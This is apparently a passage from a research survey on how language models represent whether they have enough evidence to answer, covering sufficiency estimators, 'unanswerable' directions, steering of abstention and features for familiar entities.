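
Documents with a marked answer passage give clean labels, but those labels don't account for what the model already knows. Li and colleagues therefore define sufficiency as the model's own chance of success and train an estimator called SuffiCE to predict it.

They define an evidence state, x, as a question together with some subset of its evidence. For a medical case, one state might contain only the patient's history and another might add a scan. For three-step questions from MuSiQue, the states contain none, some or all of the three supporting paragraphs. Irrelevant paragraphs fill any gaps so that every state except the one with no text has exactly three paragraphs, and the estimator can't tell these states apart by counting paragraphs.

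The model answers each state ten times, and the share of right answers estimates its success probability p*(x):

p̂(x) = (number of right answers) / 10.

A copy of the model then reads the same state and chooses between two replies, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". Its confidence is the probability of A relative to S:

c(x) = e^(ℓ_A) / (e^(ℓ_A) + e^(ℓ_S)),

where ℓ_A and ℓ_S are the raw scores that the model gives the two letters. Training adjusts the copy to minimise

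L(x) = −p̂(x) log c(x) − (1 − p̂(x)) log(1 − c(x)).

If the model answered correctly seven times out of ten, this loss is lowest at c = 0.7.

Li and colleagues want confidence to be right on average and also to change when the evidence changes. The two can come apart. Suppose a model always fails on a question without a certain paragraph and always succeeds with it. A confidence of 0.5 in both states matches the average success rate, but it can't help the model decide when to stop. They show that the mean squared error for each problem splits into two parts:

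mean of (c − p*)² = (mean of c − mean of p*)² + variance of (c − p*),

with the means and the variance taken over that problem's states. In the example the first part is zero and the second is 0.25. Training on many states of the same problem reduces both.

The next table shows Qwen3.5-9B before and after training. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and observed success, so lower is better. The change correlation is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success as the same problem gains evidence.

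| Dataset | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (emergency admissions) | 0.124 → 0.098 | 0.689 → 0.819 | 0.247 → 0.393 |
| MedQA (medical exam cases) | 0.268 → 0.107 | 0.746 → 0.815 | 0.367 → 0.630 |
| MuSiQue | 0.197 → 0.078 | 0.752 → 0.828 | 0.356 → 0.666 |

Part of the improvement in the Brier score comes from recalibration. Rescaling the untrained confidence, which keeps the states in the same order, is enough to lower the MuSiQue score to 0.099. Rescaling can't raise the AUROC, however, so the estimator has also learned to rank states better. The test sets are small, with 60 to 80 problems each.

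The clearest results come from questions in which each step depends on the one before. In one example, the model must name the arbitrator appointed by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the second names Ali as the convert, and the third names the arbitrator. On such questions, the untrained model's confidence averaged 0.71 after the first two paragraphs, but its success rate was 0.06. Training lowered its confidence at that point to 0.16. Training seems to have shifted the model from responding to how much relevant evidence it has to responding to whether it has the paragraph that contains the answer.

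### What this definition gains and loses

The main gain is that sufficiency can differ between models with the same evidence, which no label based on the text alone could capture. On the same kinds of MuSiQue states, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 25% of the time and Kimi K2.6 43%.

But a low chance of success doesn't show why the model is likely to fail. One MuSiQue question is about when the party that Alaska generally supports took control of the chamber that sets the rules of the US House and Senate. Even with all three supporting paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly only 20% of the time. SuffiCE forecast this accurately, with a confidence of 0.19. However, the prompt only lets the model answer or seek more information, and the model already has all the information it needs. Under a label based on the text, this state would count as sufficient, which suggests that the model should reason for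 longer or pass the question to a stronger model.

Success also includes lucky guesses, as in Evans's example of composite numbers. On MIMIC, which has four equally common diagnoses to choose from, random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

This target is still averaged correctness, which is the bigger problem for deciding whether models encode sufficiency separately from correctness. One of the paper's secondary measures helps a little by correlating confidence with success only among states with the same kind of evidence, such as all the MuSiQue states that contain just the first supporting paragraph. After training, this correlation was only 0.22 to 0.26 on MuSiQue across the four models. Much of the estimator's skill there therefore seems to come from recognising which paragraphs are present, which is close to judging context sufficiency. On MIMIC the correlation was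 0.45 to 0.50, but the same kind of record can be enough to diagnose one patient and not another, so this result doesn't separate sufficiency from correctness.

Like P(IK), SuffiCE can't show what the model encoded before training. Its predictions may not depend on a model's access to its own state, since an outside model with the same evidence can apparently predict as well. When Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi K2.6's success, its Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi trained to predict itself.

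The estimator's rankings carried over to new data better than its probabilities did. Training on MedQA raised Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC on MIMIC from 0.689 to 0.746 but worsened its Brier score from 0.124 to 0.167. MIMIC cases are easier, so the estimator's probabilities were too low. A stopping threshold chosen on one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

### A judge that reads only the text

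A separate model can assess whether the evidence is sufficient without access to the answering model's hidden states or success rate. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter judge to do this after each of a series of searches. The judge takes the question and the sentences collected so far, and either classifies them as sufficient or identifies what is missing, such as a person's country of birth. The system uses that gap to write the next query. GPT-4o-mini generated the training labels, with instructions to use only the information in the text.

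On HotpotQA, the judge wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and wrongly declared it insufficient in 31.60%. The paper is unclear about what these are percentages of. Its text calls 6.44% the false-positive rate, which would make it a share of the insufficient cases, but a figure caption gives both numbers as shares of all cases. In a similar run, the system found all the needed documents for 52.7% of questions. If the caption is right and the proportion was about the same here, the judge missed around 60% of the sufficient cases and accepted about 14% of the insufficient ones, roughly double the reported figures.

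Some of the apparent misses may also have been correct judgements. The paper counts a case as sufficient if the system has retrieved the right documents, but the judge receives only the sentences that another component selected from them. If that component dropped the sentence with the answer, the judge was right that the evidence was insufficient.

Given all three paragraphs for the Alaska question, an accurate text judge would classify the evidence as sufficient, and the system would then answer, probably wrongly. SuffiCE would correctly predict a wrong answer but would make the system search for evidence it already had. A system that used both could distinguish missing evidence from a failure to answer correctly with sufficient evidence.

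### Deciding when to ask for help

A probe that predicts failure is useful only if the model can then do something better. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested this on mathematics problems by letting a "student" model pause and ask a question of a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. They trained a small neural network on the student's hidden states from just before and just after it wrote its question. Before the teacher replied, the network predicted how often the student would reach the right final answer. If the prediction for any of several candidate questions was 0.6 or lower, the student asked for help.

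A mathematics problem normally includes all the information needed to solve it, so sufficiency is effectively fixed and the network can only be predicting correctness. Its predictions correlated modestly with whether the answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.33. Some of that correlation may come from detecting which problems are hard, since the figures pool different problems.

When the network flagged attempts on its own, at regular intervals, 30% of the flagged attempts would have ended in a wrong answer. When it was combined with a separate model that scores each reasoning step, 51% would have. The separate model's scores may therefore account for much of the combined system's ability to identify bad attempts.

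Help then did almost as much harm as good, raising accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points across all the attempts that the combined system flagged. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points where all five of the student's original answers had been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points where all five had been right, which was far more common. The teacher had no information that the student lacked, so its reply could cast doubt on an answer but not add facts. A student that answers incorrectly with full information needs to reason better, and asking a question did not reliably improve its reasoning.

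Agents that search for information have the opposite problem. More evidence could help them, but they often stop searching at the wrong time. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark called SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely act on their own judgements of the evidence. When its prompts allowed Qwen3-8B to answer without evidence, the model stopped earlier, but when it stopped did not depend on what its searches had returned. When the prompts limited the number of searches, smaller models tended to answer at the limit, whatever it was. Even stating the stopping rule in the prompt worked less well than enforcing it automatically.

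## A direction that marks questions as unanswerable

Several groups have looked for a direction in the hidden state that marks questions as unanswerable, usually questions whose answer is missing from the supplied passage. Researchers can also steer the model along such a direction to test whether it affects how often the model abstains.

### The first evidence

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether models encode that a question is unanswerable even while they make up an answer. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs. They trained a linear probe for each model and dataset on 800 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply.

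The table gives the F1 score (out of 100) for detecting unanswerable questions, as a range over the three models. A reply counts as a detection if the model declines to answer. The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Dataset | Replies, ordinary prompt | Replies, prompt with a hint | Probe, ordinary prompt | Calling every question unanswerable |
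|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

The probes did far better than the models' ordinary replies, so the hidden state carries information that those replies don't show. The result for Natural Questions is weaker than it looks, because 69% of its test questions are unanswerable.

Much of this information can also be obtained by prompting the model. When the prompt included a hint with the reply to give if the passage lacked the answer, the model's replies identified unanswerable questions about as well as the probes did on two of the three datasets. However, the hint lowered F1 on the answerable questions by 8.3%.

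A model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the last layer, so a probe there might detect a tendency to decline that is too weak to change the reply. Slobodkin and colleagues found some evidence of such a tendency. When they had the models keep several candidate replies, the candidates often included one stating that the question was unanswerable, even though the top candidate was an answer.

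They also erased the information about answerability from the last layer of one model, Flan-UL2, so that no linear probe could recover it. On SQuAD, the F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions in the model's replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some general damage. The larger fall in detection suggests that the model uses something in the erased subspace, though this could be a tendency to decline to answer.

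### Features that work on one dataset

Probes trained on one of these datasets did worse on the others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features would transfer better. They searched 131,000 features of Gemma 2 for those that best detected unanswerable questions in SQuAD. The best single feature was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for an ordinary linear probe.

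They then tried the features and the probe on four other datasets, with mixed results. Several features and the probe did well on equations with an undefined variable. The features did badly on yes/no questions about a passage. In another test, the prompt mentioned a person and asked for their age, and the question counted as answerable if the person was a celebrity. A few features did fairly well, but the probe did badly.

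The celebrity prompts never state anyone's age, so the model can answer only from training. In SQuAD, the model must judge whether a passage contains the answer. A feature that tracks whether the answer is in a passage need not track whether the model knows it from training, so some of these failures may reflect differences between the datasets. But the SQuAD features also failed on the yes/no questions, which do concern passages. The same autoencoder contained better features for those questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. *Dr. No* (2026) reports similarly uneven transfer in models that answer questions about images.

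### How to find a single direction

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for a direction that would transfer. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose documents describe invented people and events so that models can't answer from memory. From each dataset they took 1,200 examples for building directions, 800 for choosing among them and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. They prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

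The first step produces a candidate direction for each layer and each token position between the end of the prompt's text and the start of the reply. Each candidate is a difference-of-means direction pointing from the answerable examples to the unanswerable ones.

They then chose the candidate that did most to make the model abstain. They added each one to the hidden state at its own layer and position, ran the model, and recorded the probability p_un that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The score of a candidate is the average log-odds of that token:

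ψ = mean of log( p_un / (1 − p_un) ).

If a candidate raises p_un from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.2. In Llama, the winning candidate was always at layer 16 of 32, and in Gemma it was at layer 26 or 27 of 48.

To classify a new question, they scale the winning direction to length one, giving v̂, and compute s = h·v̂ from the hidden state at the same layer and position. The question counts as unanswerable if s exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ where the following distance is smallest:

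√( (1 − TPR)² + FPR² ),

where TPR is the share of unanswerable questions above the threshold and FPR is the share of answerable ones above it. A perfect detector would have a distance of zero.

### How well the direction transfers

On the dataset it came from, the direction detected 83.6% of the unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma, compared with 87.0% and 86.4% for a trained linear classifier. On new datasets, the direction's detection rate fell by 7.4 points on average and the classifier's by 30.2, which is the paper's main evidence that the direction transfers better.

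That comparison counts only unanswerable questions, so a detector can do well on it by calling nearly everything unanswerable, as happened in some cases. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD found 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but it labeled only 16.4% of the answerable ones as answerable, according to the full results of Lavi and colleagues. Macro-F1 is fairer because it counts both kinds of question equally. The figures below for new datasets are averages over the twelve ways of building a detector on one dataset and testing it on another.

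| Detector | Same dataset | New dataset | New dataset, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, Llama | 83.7 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Classifier, Llama | 86.5 | 65.9 | – |
| Direction, Gemma | 82.4 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Classifier, Gemma | 87.8 | 68.6 | – |

By this measure, the direction lost about 12 points on new datasets and the classifier lost about 20. The direction still transfers better, but the two end up within four points of each other.

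The last column shows the results after Lavi and colleagues kept the direction but chose a new threshold using labelled examples from the new dataset. Most of the loss disappeared, so the direction still ranks questions well on new data, and it is mainly the threshold that fails to transfer. They did not report results for the classifier with a new threshold, which might also recover some of its loss.

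They also examined 100 of the direction's errors and judged that in 26 of them the dataset's label was wrong. For example, "Where is the ileum located in the body?" is labeled unanswerable, although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. The direction may therefore be more accurate than its scores suggest. But they checked only its errors, and any wrong labels among its apparent successes would lower its true accuracy.

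### Adding and subtracting the direction

Lavi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding α·v̂ to the hidden state, with α between −2 and 2. Without steering, the two models abstained on about 64% of the unanswerable test questions. At α = 2, they abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At α = −2, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%.

Moving the hidden state along this direction strongly affects abstention. The paper describes the subtraction as ablation, but subtracting a fixed amount can push the state well past zero and towards "answerable". This is therefore a steering result, and it doesn't show how much the models normally rely on the direction.

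### A judgement or a disposition?

Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for how effectively it made a model write "unanswerable". The direction might encode a judgement that the passage lacks the answer or a disposition to decline. The steering results fit both interpretations, because a model would abstain on answerable questions whether it wrongly judged every passage insufficient or was disposed to decline. The direction's success at classifying questions also fits both, because models decline more often when the answer is missing. Research on confidence faces a similar problem with commit-readiness, a model's internal disposition to stand by an answer it has given.

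On RepLiQA, the direction identified 96.1% of the unanswerable questions, but Llama abstained on only 41.9% of them. This is evidence that the direction encodes a judgement that the question is unanswerable, rather than a disposition to abstain. It could still encode a disposition that is usually too weak to affect the reply, since Slobodkin and colleagues found abstentions among models' lower-ranked candidate replies.

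A first test would hold behaviour fixed by comparing only questions that the model answers. A judgement signal should still separate the unanswerable ones from the answerable ones. Among unanswerable questions, a disposition signal should separate those the model declines from those it answers. Separation among answered questions can't rule out a weak disposition, though, because the model might have been closer to declining the unanswerable ones.

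A more decisive test would tell the model to write "unanswerable" when the passage *does* contain the answer, and to guess when it doesn't. If the signal reflects a judgement that the answer is missing, it would stay high for passages that lack the answer. If it reflects a disposition to write "unanswerable", it would now be high for passages that contain the answer. Steering allows a similar check. Adding a direction that represents the judgement should push the model towards "no" when it is asked whether the passage contains the answer, and towards "yes" when it is asked whether the answer is missing. If the direction represents a disposition to decline, there is no reason to expect the effect to reverse in this way. Lavi and colleagues did not run either test.

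Later steering experiments give mixed evidence. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built separate directions from passages that lack the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The cosine similarity between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so the directions overlap but "unanswerable" does not correspond to a single one.

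Steering with the main component that the three directions shared raised abstention to 78–100% on the datasets they came from, compared with at most 13% for a random direction. It also raised abstention to 88–93% on ordinary trivia questions. Steered models often gave false reasons. For example, Llama 3.1 said there was no record of anyone having children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When Lim and colleagues steered it with the direction from SQuAD alone, it said a passage had no information about a network link that the passage plainly describes.

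These replies could come from a false judgement that the question is unanswerable, or from a disposition to decline for which the model then invents a reason. Results from Qwen3.5-9B give some support to the false-judgement explanation. In 60% of its steered replies, the model objected that the question could not properly be answered and then answered anyway, which would be unexpected if it were simply disposed to withhold answers. But the same direction also made models abstain too often in open-ended conversation, where there may be no missing fact to detect. Lim and colleagues leave open whether the direction is specific to unanswerable questions or makes models withhold answers more generally.

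Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tried to remove irrelevant differences from the direction itself by building pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. Directions from these pairs controlled abstention more strongly than directions from unrelated datasets. But the directions also affected one another. When they subtracted a direction built from harmful requests, Qwen3-4B made up an actress for a film character it had previously said it didn't recall. This suggests that the directions partly reflect a general tendency to withhold answers, and Itai and colleagues say their meaning is unresolved.

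Work on harmful requests shows that researchers can sometimes separate a model's judgement from the decision it informs. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) takes a direction for harmfulness from the instruction and a direction for refusal from the point where the model decides whether to refuse. In GPT-OSS, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. A similar comparison for unanswerable questions would need to find the model's judgement that a question is unanswerable without relying on whether the model abstains.

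### A model that abstains equally on both kinds of question

A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions and is clearly not a disposition to abstain. The experiment used SelfAware, a dataset of questions without passages. The answerable questions come from trivia and question-answering benchmarks, while the unanswerable ones are subjective, hypothetical, philosophical or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, classified each of Llama's replies as an answer or an abstention.

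| Question | Abstained | Answered | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 | 24.4% |

The experimenters concluded that the model represents answerability but often fails to act on it. Basu and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap, in which a model's internal knowledge did not reliably correct its outputs. But the abstentions of the experimenters' model appear almost unrelated to the dataset's labels, although the 24.4% taken alone suggests that it is too reluctant to abstain. It abstained slightly more often on the answerable questions, and a difference this small could be chance (p ≈ 0.06).

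The direction passes part of the first test above. Among unanswerable questions, the ones the model answered lay about a third of a standard deviation further towards the "unanswerable" side than the ones it declined. If the direction encoded a tendency to abstain, the declined questions would lie further towards that side. So it encodes something else, though not necessarily a judgement that information is missing.

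The experiment also included a probe trained to detect correct abstentions. It reached only 74.1%, which was taken as a sign that the model represents its own abstention weakly. If that test covered all 3,369 questions, the figure is hard to interpret. A perfect answerability detector would catch all 252 correct abstentions and reject the 2,337 answerable questions among the other 3,117, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. A probe that scores lower fails to use information that the hidden state plainly contains. The likely cause is the default cutoff, which works badly when only 7% of examples are positive.

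### What the SelfAware labels measure

SelfAware's labels record whether a question has a definite answer, not whether this model knows it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that the same Llama model correctly answered only 42% of a sample of SelfAware's answerable questions. Many of the 641 abstentions on answerable questions may have been appropriate because the model did not know the answer.

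The other label has the reverse problem, because a good reply to a philosophical question may set out several views without saying "I don't know". The experiment's table classes all 780 replies to unanswerable questions as hallucinations, but some may have been reasonable discussions.

The 3B judge adds uncertainty. The experimenters checked 15 of its labels and agreed with all of them, but a judge that is wrong 18% of the time would still pass that check about one time in twenty. Random errors would pull both abstention rates towards 50% and hide a real difference between them. Only errors that were more common in one set of replies than the other could reverse which rate is higher, for instance if the judge often missed abstentions in long, discursive replies.

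The largest problem for the 97.4% is that trivia questions and philosophical questions use different words. A classifier that Wagner trained only on the words of SelfAware questions, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Hidden-state probes in five models reached 0.97 to 0.99, so they detect more than this classifier did, but much of the signal is available from vocabulary. This difference in style could also explain why Llama answered the questions furthest along the direction, since the most typically philosophical questions may also invite the most discussion.

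Wagner's experiment helps separate answerability from correctness. Wagner trained a direction to distinguish correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones, leaving out answerable questions that the model got wrong. When Wagner tested the direction on those omitted questions, it grouped them with the correctly answered ones. It separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. A correctness detector would have done the reverse. The direction therefore tracks the type of question much more than the model's success, though the difference between the types may be partly one of style.

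The directions that Lavi and colleagues built from passages could not reflect SelfAware's style, yet they reached an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware after a change of threshold. They reached only 59 to 62 on CREPE, a set of Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise. CREPE is a better test because both kinds of question come from the same forum, and Wagner's word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on it. Directions that Wagner fitted on CREPE itself scored 0.74 to 0.78. Answer confidence scored 0.49 to 0.58, and asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored at most 0.67. So a signal remains when style is mostly controlled, but it is far weaker than the SelfAware results suggest.

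Wagner also showed that a prompt can make a model challenge premises more often without improving its judgement of which ones are false. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never challenged a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that a hidden-state probe found most suspect, and the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. When the same share of questions was chosen at random, it challenged 26% of false premises and 20% of sound ones.

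## Recognising a name without knowing the fact asked for

When a question comes without a passage, whether the model has enough to answer depends on what it learned in training, which nobody can check by reading the prompt. Much of the research on this case starts from names. A model that never encountered a basketball player's name in training is unlikely to have learned where the player was born, so an internal signal for unfamiliar names could help it abstain. But a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact needed to answer.

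### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this kind in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and asked the models for attributes such as a film's director. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

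They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on unknown and known names:

separation = (share of unknown names) − (share of known names).

A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. They calculated each feature's score for all four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favours features that work for songs and cities as well as players. They chose a known-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

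The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The known-entity feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model abstain on almost all of them, while adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention slightly. In individual examples, the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer about a famous player, and the known-entity direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

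The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a model to abstain. This suggests that fine-tuning linked abstention to a recognition signal that already existed.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier Gemma model, had an AUROC of 0.732 and was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. They left out questions the model declined to answer, but they did not control for how familiar the names were. Wrong answers are presumably more common for unfamiliar names, so this feature may partly detect unfamiliarity.

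### Whether the model relies on these features

The steering added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, which is far more than the features vary in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect on Gemma 2 2B, where steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-entity feature at the name's last token to a high value within its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it at the same token to the extreme value reached by the original steering raised abstention by 12 points.

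They also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the known question reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The features can control abstention when steered strongly, but there is little evidence that either one normally contributes much to it.

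A difference-of-means direction for familiarity did better than these single features. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown questions into known ones reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but copying from known into unknown removed only 7%. This would be expected if the model stores the information in more than one place, as in Jiang's (y, y) example. In Gemma, the first swap reproduced 27% of the gap and the second removed 61%.

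### Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how recognising a name could lead to an answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model, with 30 million features, and mapped which features strengthened or suppressed others on a particular prompt. They then checked the map by changing some of those features in the original model.

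"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a group of "can't answer" features that promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". Features that are active on almost any user request activate this group, so not answering appears to be the default. Features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

| Request | Name familiar? | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
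|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Inactive or weak | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | Active | Declines to answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Suppressed | Names a paper Karpathy did not write |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | Active | Declines to answer |

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Underspecified".

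The Jordan and Batkin examples can't show whether the circuit detects a familiar name or the required fact. Haiku has both for Jordan and neither for Batkin, so we would see the same behaviour whichever one the circuit detected.

Asked for a paper by Karpathy, an AI researcher, Haiku recognised the name but gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not co-write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them strongly enough, Haiku abstained. So recognising the name seems to have put the model in the state it is normally in when it has enough to answer, even though it could not name a correct paper. The prompt about Batson is a useful comparison because it makes the same request and changes only how familiar the researcher is.

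This fits Harding's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent its subject. If the "known answer" features represent having enough to answer, they were wrong in the Karpathy case. But if they represent only that the name is familiar, they were accurate, and the error came from using familiarity as a proxy for having the fact.

Karpathy has written well-known papers, and Haiku may instead have learned about one but failed to retrieve it. In that case it had enough to answer but still answered wrongly. We can't tell from a single wrong reply whether Haiku never learned the fact or failed to retrieve it.

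Che and Li tested the related case where a model may have the fact but not recognise the name. They asked Gemma about the same entity by its common name and by a rare alias, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the alias question recovered almost all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. That feature alone therefore does not give the model access to the fact.

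The circuit is also only partly understood. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful examples to present. Their interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity. Activating the "unknown name" features also failed to make Haiku abstain on the Jordan prompt, although the simple version of the circuit implies that it should.

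### Newer models and different defaults

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) extended the steering result to Gemma-4-12B, using a familiarity direction built from 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered abstention on the others from 73% to 0%, and the model then made up fluent biographies.

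The steering strengths were about 39% and 13% of the hidden state's length. These are much smaller than in Ferrando's experiment, but Brzezinka applied them at every token. Random directions of the same size made the text incoherent, so the changes were still large. Brzezinka also built and tested the direction on the same athletes, so the effect may be smaller for other names.

Brzezinka's larger dataset contains 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. On a test subset, a probe separated real from invented names in Qwen3-14B with an AUROC of 0.859. But when Brzezinka asked the model who or what each one was, its answers were mostly right for only 7 of 240 real entities. So a probe can detect that a name is real even when the model can say almost nothing accurate about it. Some of the probe's success may come from spelling, since a classifier that used only letter patterns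 reached 0.786.

Familiarity is still a useful guide to accuracy in some models. Bielik-11B, a model trained mainly for Polish, answered 6% of questions correctly for the tenth of entities least viewed on Polish Wikipedia and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. The probe's familiarity score also rose with popularity. Among real entities, those the model mostly got right tended to score higher than those it mostly got wrong (AUROC 0.764).

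Models differ in whether they act on familiarity. The Qwen, Bielik and PLLuM models that Brzezinka tested each gave 1,600 answers and never abstained, although probes could separate real names from invented ones in every model. Gemma-4-12B abstained on 52–64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so its abstention depends on the type of question as well as any familiarity signal.

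Not all models abstain by default as Haiku does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that Qwen3-1.7B wrongly answered about two-thirds of 153 obscure questions about events before its training cutoff, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, and never abstained on them. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about later events, and nearly all the questions about those events named a year. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. The default may depend on how developers train a model after its initial training.

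Another experiment on Qwen3-1.7B suggests that abstention and access to a fact are partly separate. When steering made the model start its replies with words typical of an abstention, it still gave the right answer to about half of the questions it had answered correctly before steering.

A direction that detects unfamiliar names can also give little control over whether a model abstains. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one that separated real from invented entities perfectly, but steering with it barely changed behaviour and could even increase fabrication. This happened in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) states a related conclusion in its title, that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

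### Controlling which facts a model has seen

An experimenter can find out whether a model had a fact by teaching it invented facts and recording which ones. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B. Suslov generated 2,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, city, street address, year of moving in and housemate. Ada Dalewood, for instance, was born in 1961 and lives in Amberhaven with Samuel Yarrow.

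Suslov trained the model on questions about 1,000 of these people and left out the other 1,000. After five passes through 155,844 questions and answers, the model answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. Each name paired one of 40 first names with one of 50 surnames, so a first name or surname alone reveals little about whether the training data included that person.

Suslov then trained two small neural networks together while keeping the language model fixed. The first took the hidden state at the end of a question and predicted whether the biographies it was about were "shown" in training, "unshown" or "mixed", meaning that the question was about one person from each group. The second also took the hidden state at the end of the reply, along with a summary from the first network, and predicted how reliable the reply was. Suslov used 10,000 questions for training and 2,000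 about different people for testing.

The next table gives the labels for the test questions. The split between 798 and 2 comes from Suslov's control results.

| Biographies | Questions | Exposure label | Reliability label |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 800 | Shown | Reliable: 798; questionable: 2 |
| Left out | 800 | Unshown | No training evidence: 800 |
| One of each | 400 | Mixed | Questionable: 400 |

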